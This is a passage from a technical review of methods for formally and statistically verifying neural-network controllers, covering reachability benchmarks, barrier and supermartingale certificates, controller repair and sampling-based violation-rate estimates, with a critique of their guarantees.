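The remaining five benchmarks involve pendulums, a cart with a rotating weight, a cart balancing a pole and a simple aeroplane. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks. The list of solved problems has hardly changed, although JuliaReach got faster on several of them.

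The number of control steps seems to matter a lot. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof must cover 500 steps. CORA completed the proof only after the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. Docking is also hard to verify, although it takes only 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The spacecraft behaves well in CORA's simulations, but the computed set of reachable states grows uncontrollably.

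How a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark includes one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove the ordinary controller safe and 2.3 seconds for the other.

Some of the properties turned out to be false. Three tools found that the aeroplane, which has 12 state variables, can leave its safe range, and each took less than seven seconds. A double pendulum breaks its limits when it starts from one corner of its starting box, even though the benchmark calls its controller the "more robust" of two. (The designers also gave it stricter limits than the other one.)

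The verdicts also depend on how each tool models the system. The real controllers hold each action until the next update, but immrax models them as responding continuously. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools had proved the property. Both verdicts can be correct because they apply to different closed loops. On the rigid-body task, the competition report lists immrax as having refuted the property in its table but as having proved it in the text.

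The safety property in the aircraft benchmark should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to an advisory, but some tools cannot handle all the choices. The rules therefore let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the middle option but found a violation under the worse one, so the first result alone does not show that the aircraft is safe.

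### Policies that choose at random

Some policies draw their actions at random, using probabilities set by the network, for example 90% for braking and 10% for coasting. A few unlucky draws might cause a crash, so it is useful to know how likely that is. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) proves upper limits on the probability that such a policy reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

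One method groups nearby states into regions. For each region, it uses mixed-integer programming to bound the network's scores, which give a lowest and highest probability for each action. If the two are far apart, it splits the region. It also computes a region that contains every state each action could lead to. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite network of regions in which every link has a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. The method then assumes the worst value in every range.

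Suppose the policy brakes with a probability between 0.9 and 0.97 in every region on the way to an obstacle, and that failing to brake at either of the next two steps causes a crash. The crash probability is then at most 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the policy actually brakes 97% of the time, the crash probability is about 6%. The 19% bound is still valid, and splitting the regions would lower it.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers. For a policy that must keep a ball bouncing, they proved that the chance of failure within 20 steps is zero. With rectangular regions and a shortcut that merges overlapping ones, they could prove only that the same policy's chance of failure was at most 63%. On a cruise-control task, the upper bound on the chance of failure within seven steps ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely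 the method split them. The 3.1% bound took about two and a half hours to compute. For a pendulum, the upper bound was 5.7% over six steps.

These limits are proved, like the probabilities for noisy inputs, so they have no confidence level. The method uses samples only to choose where to split a region. But a high limit doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because the true failure probability may be much lower. A reader who saw only the 62% limit for cruise control might reject a controller whose failure probability is at most 3.1%.

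### Certificates

A certificate lets us reason about whole trajectories by checking states one at a time. The oldest kind, the Lyapunov function, proves that a machine settles at a target state. It assigns each state x a number V(x), a little like energy. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease with every step. For the machine whose distance halves at each step, V(x) = x² works because each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value.

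Li and colleagues check the condition for a learned controller by combining the controller, the equations of motion and V into one function, V(x) − V(next x). They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that this function is positive throughout a box of states, except for a small tolerance around the target, where V cannot fall any further. But V could fall at every point in the box while the machine moves out of it into unchecked states. So they verify the condition only where V is below some level ρ, and also prove that the next state is still in the box. Since V keeps falling, it can never rise back above ρ, and the machine stays in the region that the proof covers.

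For safety, engineers use a barrier function B, which separates the states that the machine can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the machine's motion makes it fall.

The system can get from a starting state to an unsafe one only if B rises through zero, which the last condition makes impossible. For the braking car, one candidate is B = v²/8 − d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. This is the distance the car would need to stop if it braked at only 4 m/s², minus the distance it has. If the controller brakes at the full 5 m/s² whenever B reaches zero, B changes at a rate of −5v/4 + v = −v/4, which is negative as long as the car is moving. The car therefore never hits the obstacle if it starts with B at or below zero. At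 10 m/s, it must start at least 12.5 metres away to meet this condition.

Researchers can write a barrier function by hand for only a few systems, so they train a second neural network to serve as one. They usually train the network until it meets the barrier conditions on a sample of states, then use a verifier to check every state. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it to the training set and repeat the process. The training does not have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check. The same process can also adjust the controller, which helps when no barrier function exists for the original one.

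In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine the two stages. Their training pushes whole sets of states through the network and penalises the worst value that each condition could take. Once the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the proof is complete. They ran the training ten times, from different random weights, on each of 13 systems with up to nine state variables. Every run succeeded, in 19 seconds or less on average. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, succeeded in seven out of ten attempts on a system with six variables and eight out of ten on a system with eight.

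If the search fails, the system may still be safe. On one of the 13 systems, the simplest network that Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried never became a valid barrier within 10,000 rounds of training, while a deeper one usually did. The system was safe, but the simple network could not represent a function that proved it.

### Certificates for random motion

Gusts of wind and slipping wheels make a machine's motion partly random. A proof that it never reaches an unsafe state may then be impossible, because an unlikely series of gusts could always push it there. A supermartingale certificate gives a limit on the probability instead. (A supermartingale is a random quantity that is never expected to rise.) Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one to bound the probability that a machine reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state first. Their function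 V has to satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe states, V falls on average.

The machine then reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. To see why, suppose it enters an unsafe state with probability p. V is at least β in those cases and never negative in the others, so its average is at least pβ. But the average started at 1 or less and cannot have risen, so pβ ≤ 1 and p ≤ 1/β. The machine also cannot run forever without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state, because the average of V would keep falling and eventually become negative. With β = 20, the machine reaches its goal safely at least 95% of the time.

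The fourth condition is the hardest to check. For a system with one variable, the average rate of change of V is f·V′ + ½g²·V″, where f is the average motion and g is the strength of the noise. The second term appears because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards. This term includes a second derivative, which ReLU networks do not have everywhere, so Kong and colleagues use smooth networks.

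They divide the state space into cells, bound each condition over each cell, and add up the violations. As with Kranzlmüller and colleagues, a total of zero proves that every condition holds in every cell. The total also depends on the controller's weights, so they can train the controller and the certificate together. They did this for four systems, including a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight. In each case they proved a success probability of at least 95%, and every simulated run succeeded. The aircraft model has only three state variables, but training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

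### Checking every state or a sample of them

Kong and colleagues also developed a version that checks the same four conditions at random states instead of in every cell. They first train the certificate in any convenient way, then freeze everything except the last layer and adjust that layer to make β as large as possible while all the sampled states meet the conditions. Because the last layer is a weighted sum, this adjustment is a linear program, which can be solved quickly even with a million samples.

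The guarantee has the same general form as the sampled claims about volume. With confidence 1 − δ, the states that break a condition make up at most a fraction ε of the total, as long as the number of samples is at least 2(ln(1/δ) + m)/ε, where m is the number of weights in the last layer. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. Kong and colleagues compared the two versions on a standard random process that they could extend to any number of variables:

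| State variables | Time to check every cell | Time to check 100,000 samples | States that may break a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 s | 9.5 s | 0.13% |
| 3 | 11 min | 9.4 s | 0.13% |
| 4 | 71 min | 2.8 s | 0.056% |
| 5 | 32 h | 2.8 s | 0.056% |
| 10 | Not attempted | 9.5 s | 0.13% |

All the sampled results hold with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. With a million samples, the values in the last column shrink to about a tenth and the running time grows about tenfold.

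For the smaller systems, the exhaustive version proved a success probability of at least 95%, the target that Kong and colleagues had set. The sampled version reports a higher figure, 99.994%, for the system with ten variables. That figure is 1 − 1/β, and it is a valid lower limit only if the four conditions also hold in the small set of states that the samples may have missed. If they fail there, the theorem gives no limit, even though δ is tiny, because δ concerns only the size of that set.

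A set with 0.13% of the states could reduce the success probability by much more than 0.13%. The argument for 1 − 1/β needs V to fall on average all the way along each path, and many paths could run through the same small region. In ten dimensions, if the samples are uniform, a box with 0.13% of the volume can span more than half of the range of every variable, because 0.0013 to the power 1/10 is about 0.51, and a machine could spend most of its time in such a box.

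Sampling can catch bad certificates. When Kong and colleagues tested their certificates before adjusting the last layer, at least one sample violated a condition in every case study. They describe sampling as a principled way to check systems with too many variables for an exhaustive check, but acknowledge that its guarantee is weaker.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, retraining the controller on the failures changes the whole network and can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last action before the crash may not work either, because the decision that mattered may have come many steps earlier, as with the car that brakes at 8 metres. ReachECO, a repair method developed by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed reachability analysis to find which decisions to change.

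The tool works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use a type of network that they can train in the normal way and then convert exactly into a digital circuit. Reachability analysis is much easier for these controllers because the tool can look up the action in each cell instead of bounding a network's output.

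ReachECO moves the reachable set forward until some part of it is about to become unsafe, then looks for a different action at that point. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe way to continue for two steps, then three, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one choice per cell that fixes all of them, preferably close to the original. ReachECO then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. Any controller it returns is proven safe within the model of the machine. If a repair exists among the actions it tries and its bounds are tight enough to confirm it, ReachECO will find one unless the solver runs out of time.

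On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each and reached a fixed point, so the proofs cover all future time. They also cover about 96% of the starting states in the test range from which the car can avoid a crash. These proofs guarantee far more than the five-second proof in the competition, but the problem is simpler because the car in front never changes speed. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the controllers safe did not reduce performance here. When Kresse and colleagues gave an existing retraining method the same information about which states are unsafe, none of the controllers it produced was safe in every test run.

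The docking results are more surprising, since no tool in the competition could settle that benchmark. Kresse and colleagues trained three new controllers for it and proved all three safe from a larger starting region through to docking, more than 850 steps later. The longest of the three runs took a little over an hour. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes in five cells. The third was safe in only 76% of test runs from the starting region until ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The competition's own controller, an ordinary neural network, has still not been proved safe. The type of controller probably explains much of the difference, since one of the three was proved safe without any changes.

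In the last test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the reachability analysis found that one was possible at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated car had almost never entered some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original controller had a rare fault that did not appear in the simulations or whether the bounds were too loose to prove it safe.

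## Semi-formal verification: sampled bounds and the violation rate

A verifier stops and reports a property as false once it finds one counterexample, so a controller that fails on a tiny part of its input region can get the same verdict as one that fails on half of it. Rules such as "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" cover so many situations that trained networks nearly always break them somewhere, so a yes-or-no verdict hardly helps an engineer choose between hundreds of candidates. The violation rate, the share of the region on which the controller breaks the rule, would help, but computing it requires checking the whole region rather than finding one bad point. Semi-formal methods make this practical by replacing some of the proof with samples.

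### Bounds from twenty samples

SFV (short for semi-formal verification), the method that Corsi and colleagues published in 2020, works like this for the rule "turning right must score lower than turning left":

1. Start with the whole input region as one box.
2. Draw n random points in the box, run each through the network, and record the lowest and highest score for each action.
3. If the highest score for "right" is below the lowest score for "left", label the box safe. If the lowest score for "right" is above the highest score for "left", label it unsafe.
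4. If the two ranges overlap, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen input and go back to step 2 for each half.
5. Add up the volumes. The safe boxes divided by the whole region give the safe rate, and the unsafe boxes give the violation rate.

Apart from step 2, this is ordinary branch and bound. In that step, a formal verifier would compute bounds that no output in the box can exceed, while SFV uses the most extreme outputs it sampled.

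The appeal of this shortcut is clear on large boxes. Corsi and colleagues compared SFV with Neurify, a leading formal verifier at the time, on a network whose output varied by about 0.0091 over the entire input region. Neurify's bounds were 11 apart, more than a thousand times too wide. With n = 20, SFV's were 0.0063 apart, about 69% of the real width. (The 0.0091 also comes from sampling, with ten million points, so the true width may be slightly larger.)

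SFV's safe rate was within 1% of Neurify's on three properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Corsi and colleagues report that SFV was 400% to 726% faster, with an average of 527%. Neurify took four to six minutes per property, so SFV took roughly 40 to 60 seconds. That advantage has shrunk since 2020, at least for yes-or-no questions, because α,β-CROWN now takes only seconds on the first of these properties.

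The speed let Corsi and colleagues measure the safe rate throughout training, which is how they noticed the robot's late drop in safety while its success rate stayed high. A robot arm showed a similar drop, but on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the safe rate roughly followed the reward. The safe rate was also high at the very start of training, because the untrained networks mostly kept the system still or near where it started. Identifying a good controller therefore also requires measuring whether it does its job.

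### Why sampled bounds give false assurance

The sampled range always lies inside the true range. Sound bounds that are too wide leave a box undecided, so verification takes more time but remains correct. Sampled bounds are too narrow, so the verifier decides boxes too early. It labels a box with a small unsafe corner "safe" and one with a small safe corner "unsafe". The first mistake is much more common because any controller that an engineer would consider deploying is safe on most of its region.

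On the toy controller with c = 0.9, twenty random points miss both failing corners about 82% of the time. When they do, SFV labels the whole square safe and reports a violation rate of zero.

In the other 18% of runs, SFV finds a failure and splits the box, but it usually loses the failure again. After the first cut, each half contains one failing triangle, which makes up 1% of that half. Twenty new points miss it 82% of the time. If SFV hits it and cuts again, the triangle makes up 2% of its quarter, and the chance of a miss is 67%. In the next three boxes, the chance of a miss falls to 44%, 19% and 3%. To follow a corner down to a box with sides of 1/8, where about a third of the points fail, SFV has to hit the triangle in six boxes in a row. The probability of this is 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.33 × 0.56 × 0.81 × 0.97, or about 0.5%.

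When there are two corners to find, about 99 runs in 100 will return a violation rate of zero. In nearly one run in five, however, the samples from the first box include a real counterexample that the method later discards. Anyone using such a method should keep every failing sample, regardless of its box's final label.

In this example, increasing the sample to 3,500 points per box reduces the chance of missing the corners in the first box to below one in a trillion. But SFV has no rule for choosing n, and the right number depends on the smallest failure that matters.

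### Sound bounds and exact counts

In 2021 the same three researchers, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, introduced ProVe in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ProVe splits and labels boxes as SFV does but computes the bounds by interval propagation, so every label is a proof. Intervals are loose on large boxes, so ProVe has to cut the region into many small ones. It writes each round of cuts as a matrix multiplication so that a GPU can process many boxes in parallel.

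ProVe would have to keep cutting some boxes on the border between safe and unsafe inputs forever, so it stops at a chosen resolution ε. For a mobile robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of its distance sensor. If any boxes are still undecided at that point, ProVe can only give a range for the violation rate, as in the 625-cell example. ProVe also returns the list of unsafe boxes, which can serve as a simple run-time check.

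On fifteen ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, about 22 times as long. Property 2 accounts for three-quarters of Neurify's time, and on the other fourteen properties combined, ProVe was seven or eight times as fast. ProVe was slower on several easy properties because loading the data onto the GPU took longer than the proof. The 2020 paper gives 240 seconds for Neurify on Property 2, while the 2021 paper gives 19,352, so these speed-ups depend heavily on the setup.

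An engineer can also get the exact violation rate from any complete verifier. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use the verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, they split the box in half and check each half. In their example, a small network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, fails on 8,951 of 10,201 possible input pairs, a violation rate of 87.7%.

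The time needed for exact counting rises very quickly. Later experiments by the same group took more than three hours each for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT problem, each counterexample corresponds to one way of satisfying all the clauses, so counting the counterexamples counts the solutions.

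Their faster alternative, CountingProVe, counts exactly in one small piece of the region and scales up:

1. Sample some failing inputs and cut the region at their median, so that about half of the failures fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other. Repeat until the exact method can handle what is left.
3. Multiply the number of failures by 2 for every cut, then divide by a safety factor of 2^β.
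4. Run the whole procedure t times and keep the lowest result.

A random choice of side halves the number of failures on average, however unevenly they are spread, so doubling restores the correct average. By Markov's inequality, a positive estimate with the correct average exceeds the truth by a factor of 2^β with probability at most 1/2^β. After the division in step 3, one run therefore overstates the violation rate with probability at most 1/2^β. The final result is too high only if all t runs are too high, which has probability at most 1/2^(βt). With β = 1 and ten runs, this probability is at most about one in a thousand.

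The result is a lower limit on the violation rate, so it can show that a controller is bad but not that it is good. An engineer who needs an upper limit can count the safe inputs in the same way and subtract their share from 1.

### Choosing the number of samples

ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues developed next, returns to sampled bounds but uses Wilks's result to choose n. It adds a node to the network so that the property becomes "the output is never negative". If all n samples in a box give an output of zero or more, the box is safe. If all are negative, it is unsafe. Otherwise ε-ProVe cuts it and tries again, up to a limit.

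For one box, fixed in advance, the confidence that at least a fraction R is safe is 1 − Rⁿ, as before. For the claim to hold with confidence α for m boxes at once, each needs a confidence of α^(1/m), so

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

Suppose we want 99.9% confidence that every box is at least 99.5% safe. A single box requires 1,379 samples. For 10,000 boxes, α^(1/m) is about 0.9999999, and n rises only to 3,216 per box. The number of samples per box grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes, so even a very large number of boxes is practical to check. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box throughout.

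They compared the total safe volume with an exact count where they could compute one, and otherwise with an estimate from a million random points:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe rate from ε-ProVe | Time | Reference safe rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network A | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Small test network B | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
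| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 61 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampled) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 76 s | 55.93% (sampled) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, Property 2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 27 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, Property 2 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampled) | 0.5 s |

A formal verifier confirmed both 100% results. On average over all the tests, ε-ProVe understated the safe rate by 1.27% because it leaves out boxes it could not classify. For example, on ACAS Xu 2.1, about 2.5% of the region lies outside the safe boxes, but only about 0.75% of the region violates the property.

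For the larger networks, plain random sampling gave a better estimate of the safe rate than ε-ProVe did, in about half a second (last two columns). With a million points, that estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth with 99.9% confidence, however many inputs the network has. An engineer who needs only the violation rate therefore has little reason to split the region. ε-ProVe is useful for finding where the safe inputs are, for example to retrain the controller on the rest.

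### Does the guarantee hold?

The theorem behind ε-ProVe gives two guarantees, one about how safe the returned boxes are and one about how much of the safe region they cover, and both have problems.

In their safety guarantee, Marzari and colleagues let m be the number of boxes that ε-ProVe returns. But ε-ProVe returns a box as safe only if it passes a test, and any box it tests could pass by luck. Suppose it tests ten million boxes that are all slightly less than 99.5% safe, with 3,216 samples each. About one of them will pass, so ε-ProVe will return one box, wrongly labeled safe. Therefore m has to count every box tested, including those later cut up.

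A modest increase in samples fixes this. The experiments allowed at most 18 splits. If this means that no box is more than 18 cuts deep, ε-ProVe can test at most 524,287 boxes. Setting m to that number raises the required samples per box from 3,500 to 4,006. With 3,500, the guaranteed confidence is about 98.7% rather than 99.9%.

The boxes were also much safer in practice than the theorem requires. For one two-input network, Marzari and colleagues ran the exact method on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Only two contained any unsafe inputs, and these made up 0.031% and 0.049% of their boxes. (Their supplement gives the permitted share as 0.05%, but with R = 99.5% it is 0.5%.)

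The coverage guarantee is harder to salvage. Let ε be the side of the smallest box ε-ProVe uses, as a fraction of each input's range, and let d be the number of inputs. If the safe region consists of boxes at least k times as wide as ε, the theorem guarantees that ε-ProVe will find at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of its volume. The theorem also requires R to be greater than 1 − ε^d, so that a small safe box cannot be missed inside a larger one labelled unsafe.

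With R = 99.5%, this condition requires ε^d to be greater than 0.005. As the number of inputs grows, the smallest box has to become very wide:

| Inputs | Smallest ε allowed | Largest possible k | Best coverage the theorem can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 14 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.171 | 5 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.266 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.347 | 2 | 0% |

With five or more inputs, the theorem's coverage guarantee is vacuous because three boxes of the smallest permitted width no longer fit side by side. This applies to ACAS Xu and the navigation networks. A resolution of 0.1 with five inputs would require R to be above 99.999%, or about 1.6 million samples per box. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the good coverage measured in the experiments. This half of the theorem matters less for safety, however, because missing some safe inputs is not dangerous.

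Even if both guarantees held exactly, ε-ProVe would share a weakness with the sampled certificates for random motion, because a region with a small volume can still span much of each input's range. With 22 inputs, the permitted 0.5% of the volume could be a box that covers 79% of the range of every input, and with five inputs, about 35%.

### Boxes that only look safe

A long list of boxes is hard for an engineer to use. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which is designed to produce a shorter list. It runs about 20,000 random inputs through the network to see which ones give the desired output, then trains many small decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the region into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sample gave the desired output. Because different trees divide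 the region differently, their boxes can overlap and cover areas that others miss.

These boxes look good partly because the trees placed the cuts around the good samples. RF-ProVe therefore draws n = ln δ/ln R new points in each box that has too few samples and discards the box if any new point fails. For δ = 0.001 and R = 99.5%, this again takes 1,379 points.

When Marzari and colleagues ran the method without this second test, the first samples were misleading on some tasks. On LunarLander, 3.5% of the returned volume was wrong, and on DubinsRejoin, an aerospace benchmark, 3.4% was wrong. The second test reduced the error to 0.3% on both. On a cart-pole task, the error was only 0.39% without the second test.

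They compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, a sound method whose boxes never contain a wrong point. The aim was to cover 75% of the good inputs on the first two tasks and 90% on the third:

| Task | Method | Boxes | Good inputs covered | Wrong volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PREMAP (sound) | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
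| LunarLander | PREMAP (sound) | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP (sound) | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On DubinsRejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. But on LunarLander, the sound method took only 26 seconds longer than RF-ProVe. An engineer who needs an answer once, before deployment, would do better to wait the extra time and get boxes without any wrong points.

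RF-ProVe has a problem similar to ε-ProVe's with m, because its formula gives 99.9% confidence for each box separately. Marzari and colleagues consider forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If all of these were slightly below the standard, as many as 32 might pass by luck. About 3,450 points per box would give 99.9% confidence for all of them together. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without a second test if it already contains 1,379 good samples from the training data. The tree used those samples to place its cuts, but Wilks's formula requires samples that played no part in choosing the box. The measured errors stayed within the 0.5% limit, so neither problem seems to have done much harm in these tests.

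### Sampling inside a formal verifier

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds when it uses more precise ranges for the hidden units. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* estimates these ranges from random inputs and passes them to an ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN. In a small example where the lowest possible output is −33, CROWN's lower bound improves from −42 to −34.4 with sampled ranges.

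Wilks's result limits how many inputs fall outside a sampled range but not how far outside they fall. The method (PT-LiRPA) therefore widens each range using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. If the two lowest samples are far apart, the true minimum probably lies well below both, so PT-LiRPA adds a larger margin. The margin is still an estimate. In the small example, the widened output range ends at 18.83, below the true maximum of about 18.9, but the verifier's linear bounds add enough slack to cover the difference.

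The gains on hard problems were large. On 24 instances with a medium-sized image classifier, α,β-CROWN left six undecided and took 1,430 seconds. With sampled ranges, it decided all 24 in 426 seconds. On another image benchmark, the number of undecided instances fell from two to zero and the time from 1,554 seconds to 409. The benefit was smaller for the networks most similar to learned controllers. On Property 3 of ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN decided all 45 instances without sampling, and sampling cut the time from 26 seconds to 16.

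The paper reports at least 99% confidence for these results, but there is reason to doubt that figure. The confidence formula counts only the hidden units, although the verifier splits the problem into parts and estimates new ranges for each one. The formula should also count the parts, just as m should count every box that ε-ProVe tests.

The margins may also be too small. In the paper's measurements, they averaged about 8% to 10% of the lowest sampled value, with a 1% chance of error at each end of each range. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, 99% overall confidence would require a chance of error of about 0.0005% at each end. In the formula, the margin is roughly inversely proportional to this chance, so the margins would have to be about 2,000 times as large, which is probably too large to give tight bounds.

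The paper also makes a smaller error with Wilks's formula, using 1 − Rⁿ as the confidence that at least a fraction R of values lies between the lowest and highest samples. That formula is correct when only one end of the range is bounded. For both ends, the confidence is 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ. With R = 99% and 299 samples, this is 80%, rather than the 95% given by the paper's formula. The difference is negligible in the main experiments, which use 350,000 samples. ε-ProVe avoids the problem because only the lowest output matters for calling a box safe.

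### Controllers with memory

A controller needs memory when the current sensor readings do not contain enough information. A recurrent neural network stores a summary of its past inputs in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its next action depends on both the hidden state and the current input, so an evaluation must account for which hidden states can occur.

Sampling from all possible hidden states can greatly overstate a recurrent controller's violation rate. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent controllers to move around a grid without hitting obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, uniform sampling of hidden states gave a violation rate of 23.87%, compared with 1.44% when they considered only the states the controller could reach. Most of the sampled hidden states represented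 histories that could never happen, so the error ran in the opposite direction from SFV's.

The RNN-ProVe method records the hidden states that arise in each situation during training and trains a classifier to recognise plausible ones. It then samples hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the controller chooses a bad action in the remaining states. On the 4 × 4 grid, about 127,000 of a million samples remained, and the estimated violation rate was 1.42%, with a stated margin of one percentage point. This took 0.03 seconds, compared with 223 seconds for a more exhaustive method. On an 8 × 8 grid, the two methods gave violation rates of 13.4% and 13.0%.

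RNN-ProVe computes its margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures. If n independent samples give a certain failure rate, the true rate is within a margin t of it with confidence 1 − δ. This requires n to be at least ln(2/δ)/(2t²). Measuring small rates therefore takes many samples. A margin of 0.1 percentage points with 99.9% confidence requires 3.8 million. By Wilks's formula, 6,905 samples without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but a single failure among them rules out that claim. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their method is less suitable when violations are extremely rare.

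On a 16 × 16 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 3.4%. The exhaustive method ran out of time after 45 minutes and could not check the estimate.

Even that margin may be too narrow. It includes the classifier's 1.64% error rate, but only about 13% of the sampled hidden states pass the classifier. If the error rate applies to all the samples and most of the errors are impossible states that passed, those states could make up about an eighth of the ones the estimate relies on.

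## Why a low violation rate is not a low accident rate

A violation rate weights every input in the property's region equally, but an accident rate depends on how often each input occurs in operation and on what happens after a bad decision. Even an exact violation rate can therefore be far above or far below the accident rate.

### Volume and time

The toy controller with c = 0.9 has a violation rate of 1%. If the machine spends half its time in the two failing corners, half of its decisions are unsafe, but the violation rate is still 1%. The two rates are guaranteed to match only if the machine spreads its time evenly over the whole region.

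In the 2021 paper on ProVe, Corsi and colleagues nevertheless call the violation rate "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure". Their evidence is two plots, one of the states that a controller visited in 10,000 episodes of balancing a pole on a cart, and one of the states where ProVe found violations. The controller rarely visited the unsafe states, so its failure rate on this task was probably lower than its violation rate. But the definition of the violation rate doesn't guarantee that this holds for other tasks.

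In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues repeat the claim for a simulated surgical robot, with a similar plot of 1,000 episodes that covers two of the robot's eight inputs. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) describes the same ratio of volumes as a measure of "how often a property is violated". Corsi and colleagues were more careful in the 2020 paper on SFV, where they wrote that the rate is usually "an upper or lower bound", without saying which, and pointed out that some inputs are more likely than others.

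An upper bound on the share of unsafe decisions requires an assumption about how the machine spends its time. If no combination of inputs is more than k times as likely as it would be under an even spread, that share is at most k times the violation rate. When the toy controller spends half its time in 1% of the square, k is at least 50, so the bound is at least 50%. k can be much larger when there are many inputs. If a robot with 21 inputs keeps each of them within half of its range, it uses less than one two-millionth of the input space, so k is at least two million. A violation rate of one in a million would then give a bound of at least 200%, which guarantees nothing.

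The claim may still hold for many controllers, because a rule such as "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" applies only some of the time. If an obstacle is close on the right 5% of the time and the robot breaks the rule in 10% of those moments, only 0.5% of its decisions violate the rule. But training can change how often the rule applies. When the robot in the 2020 experiments learned to take shorter paths near obstacles, it probably spent more time in situations where a wrong turn was dangerous.

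### From one decision to a whole mission

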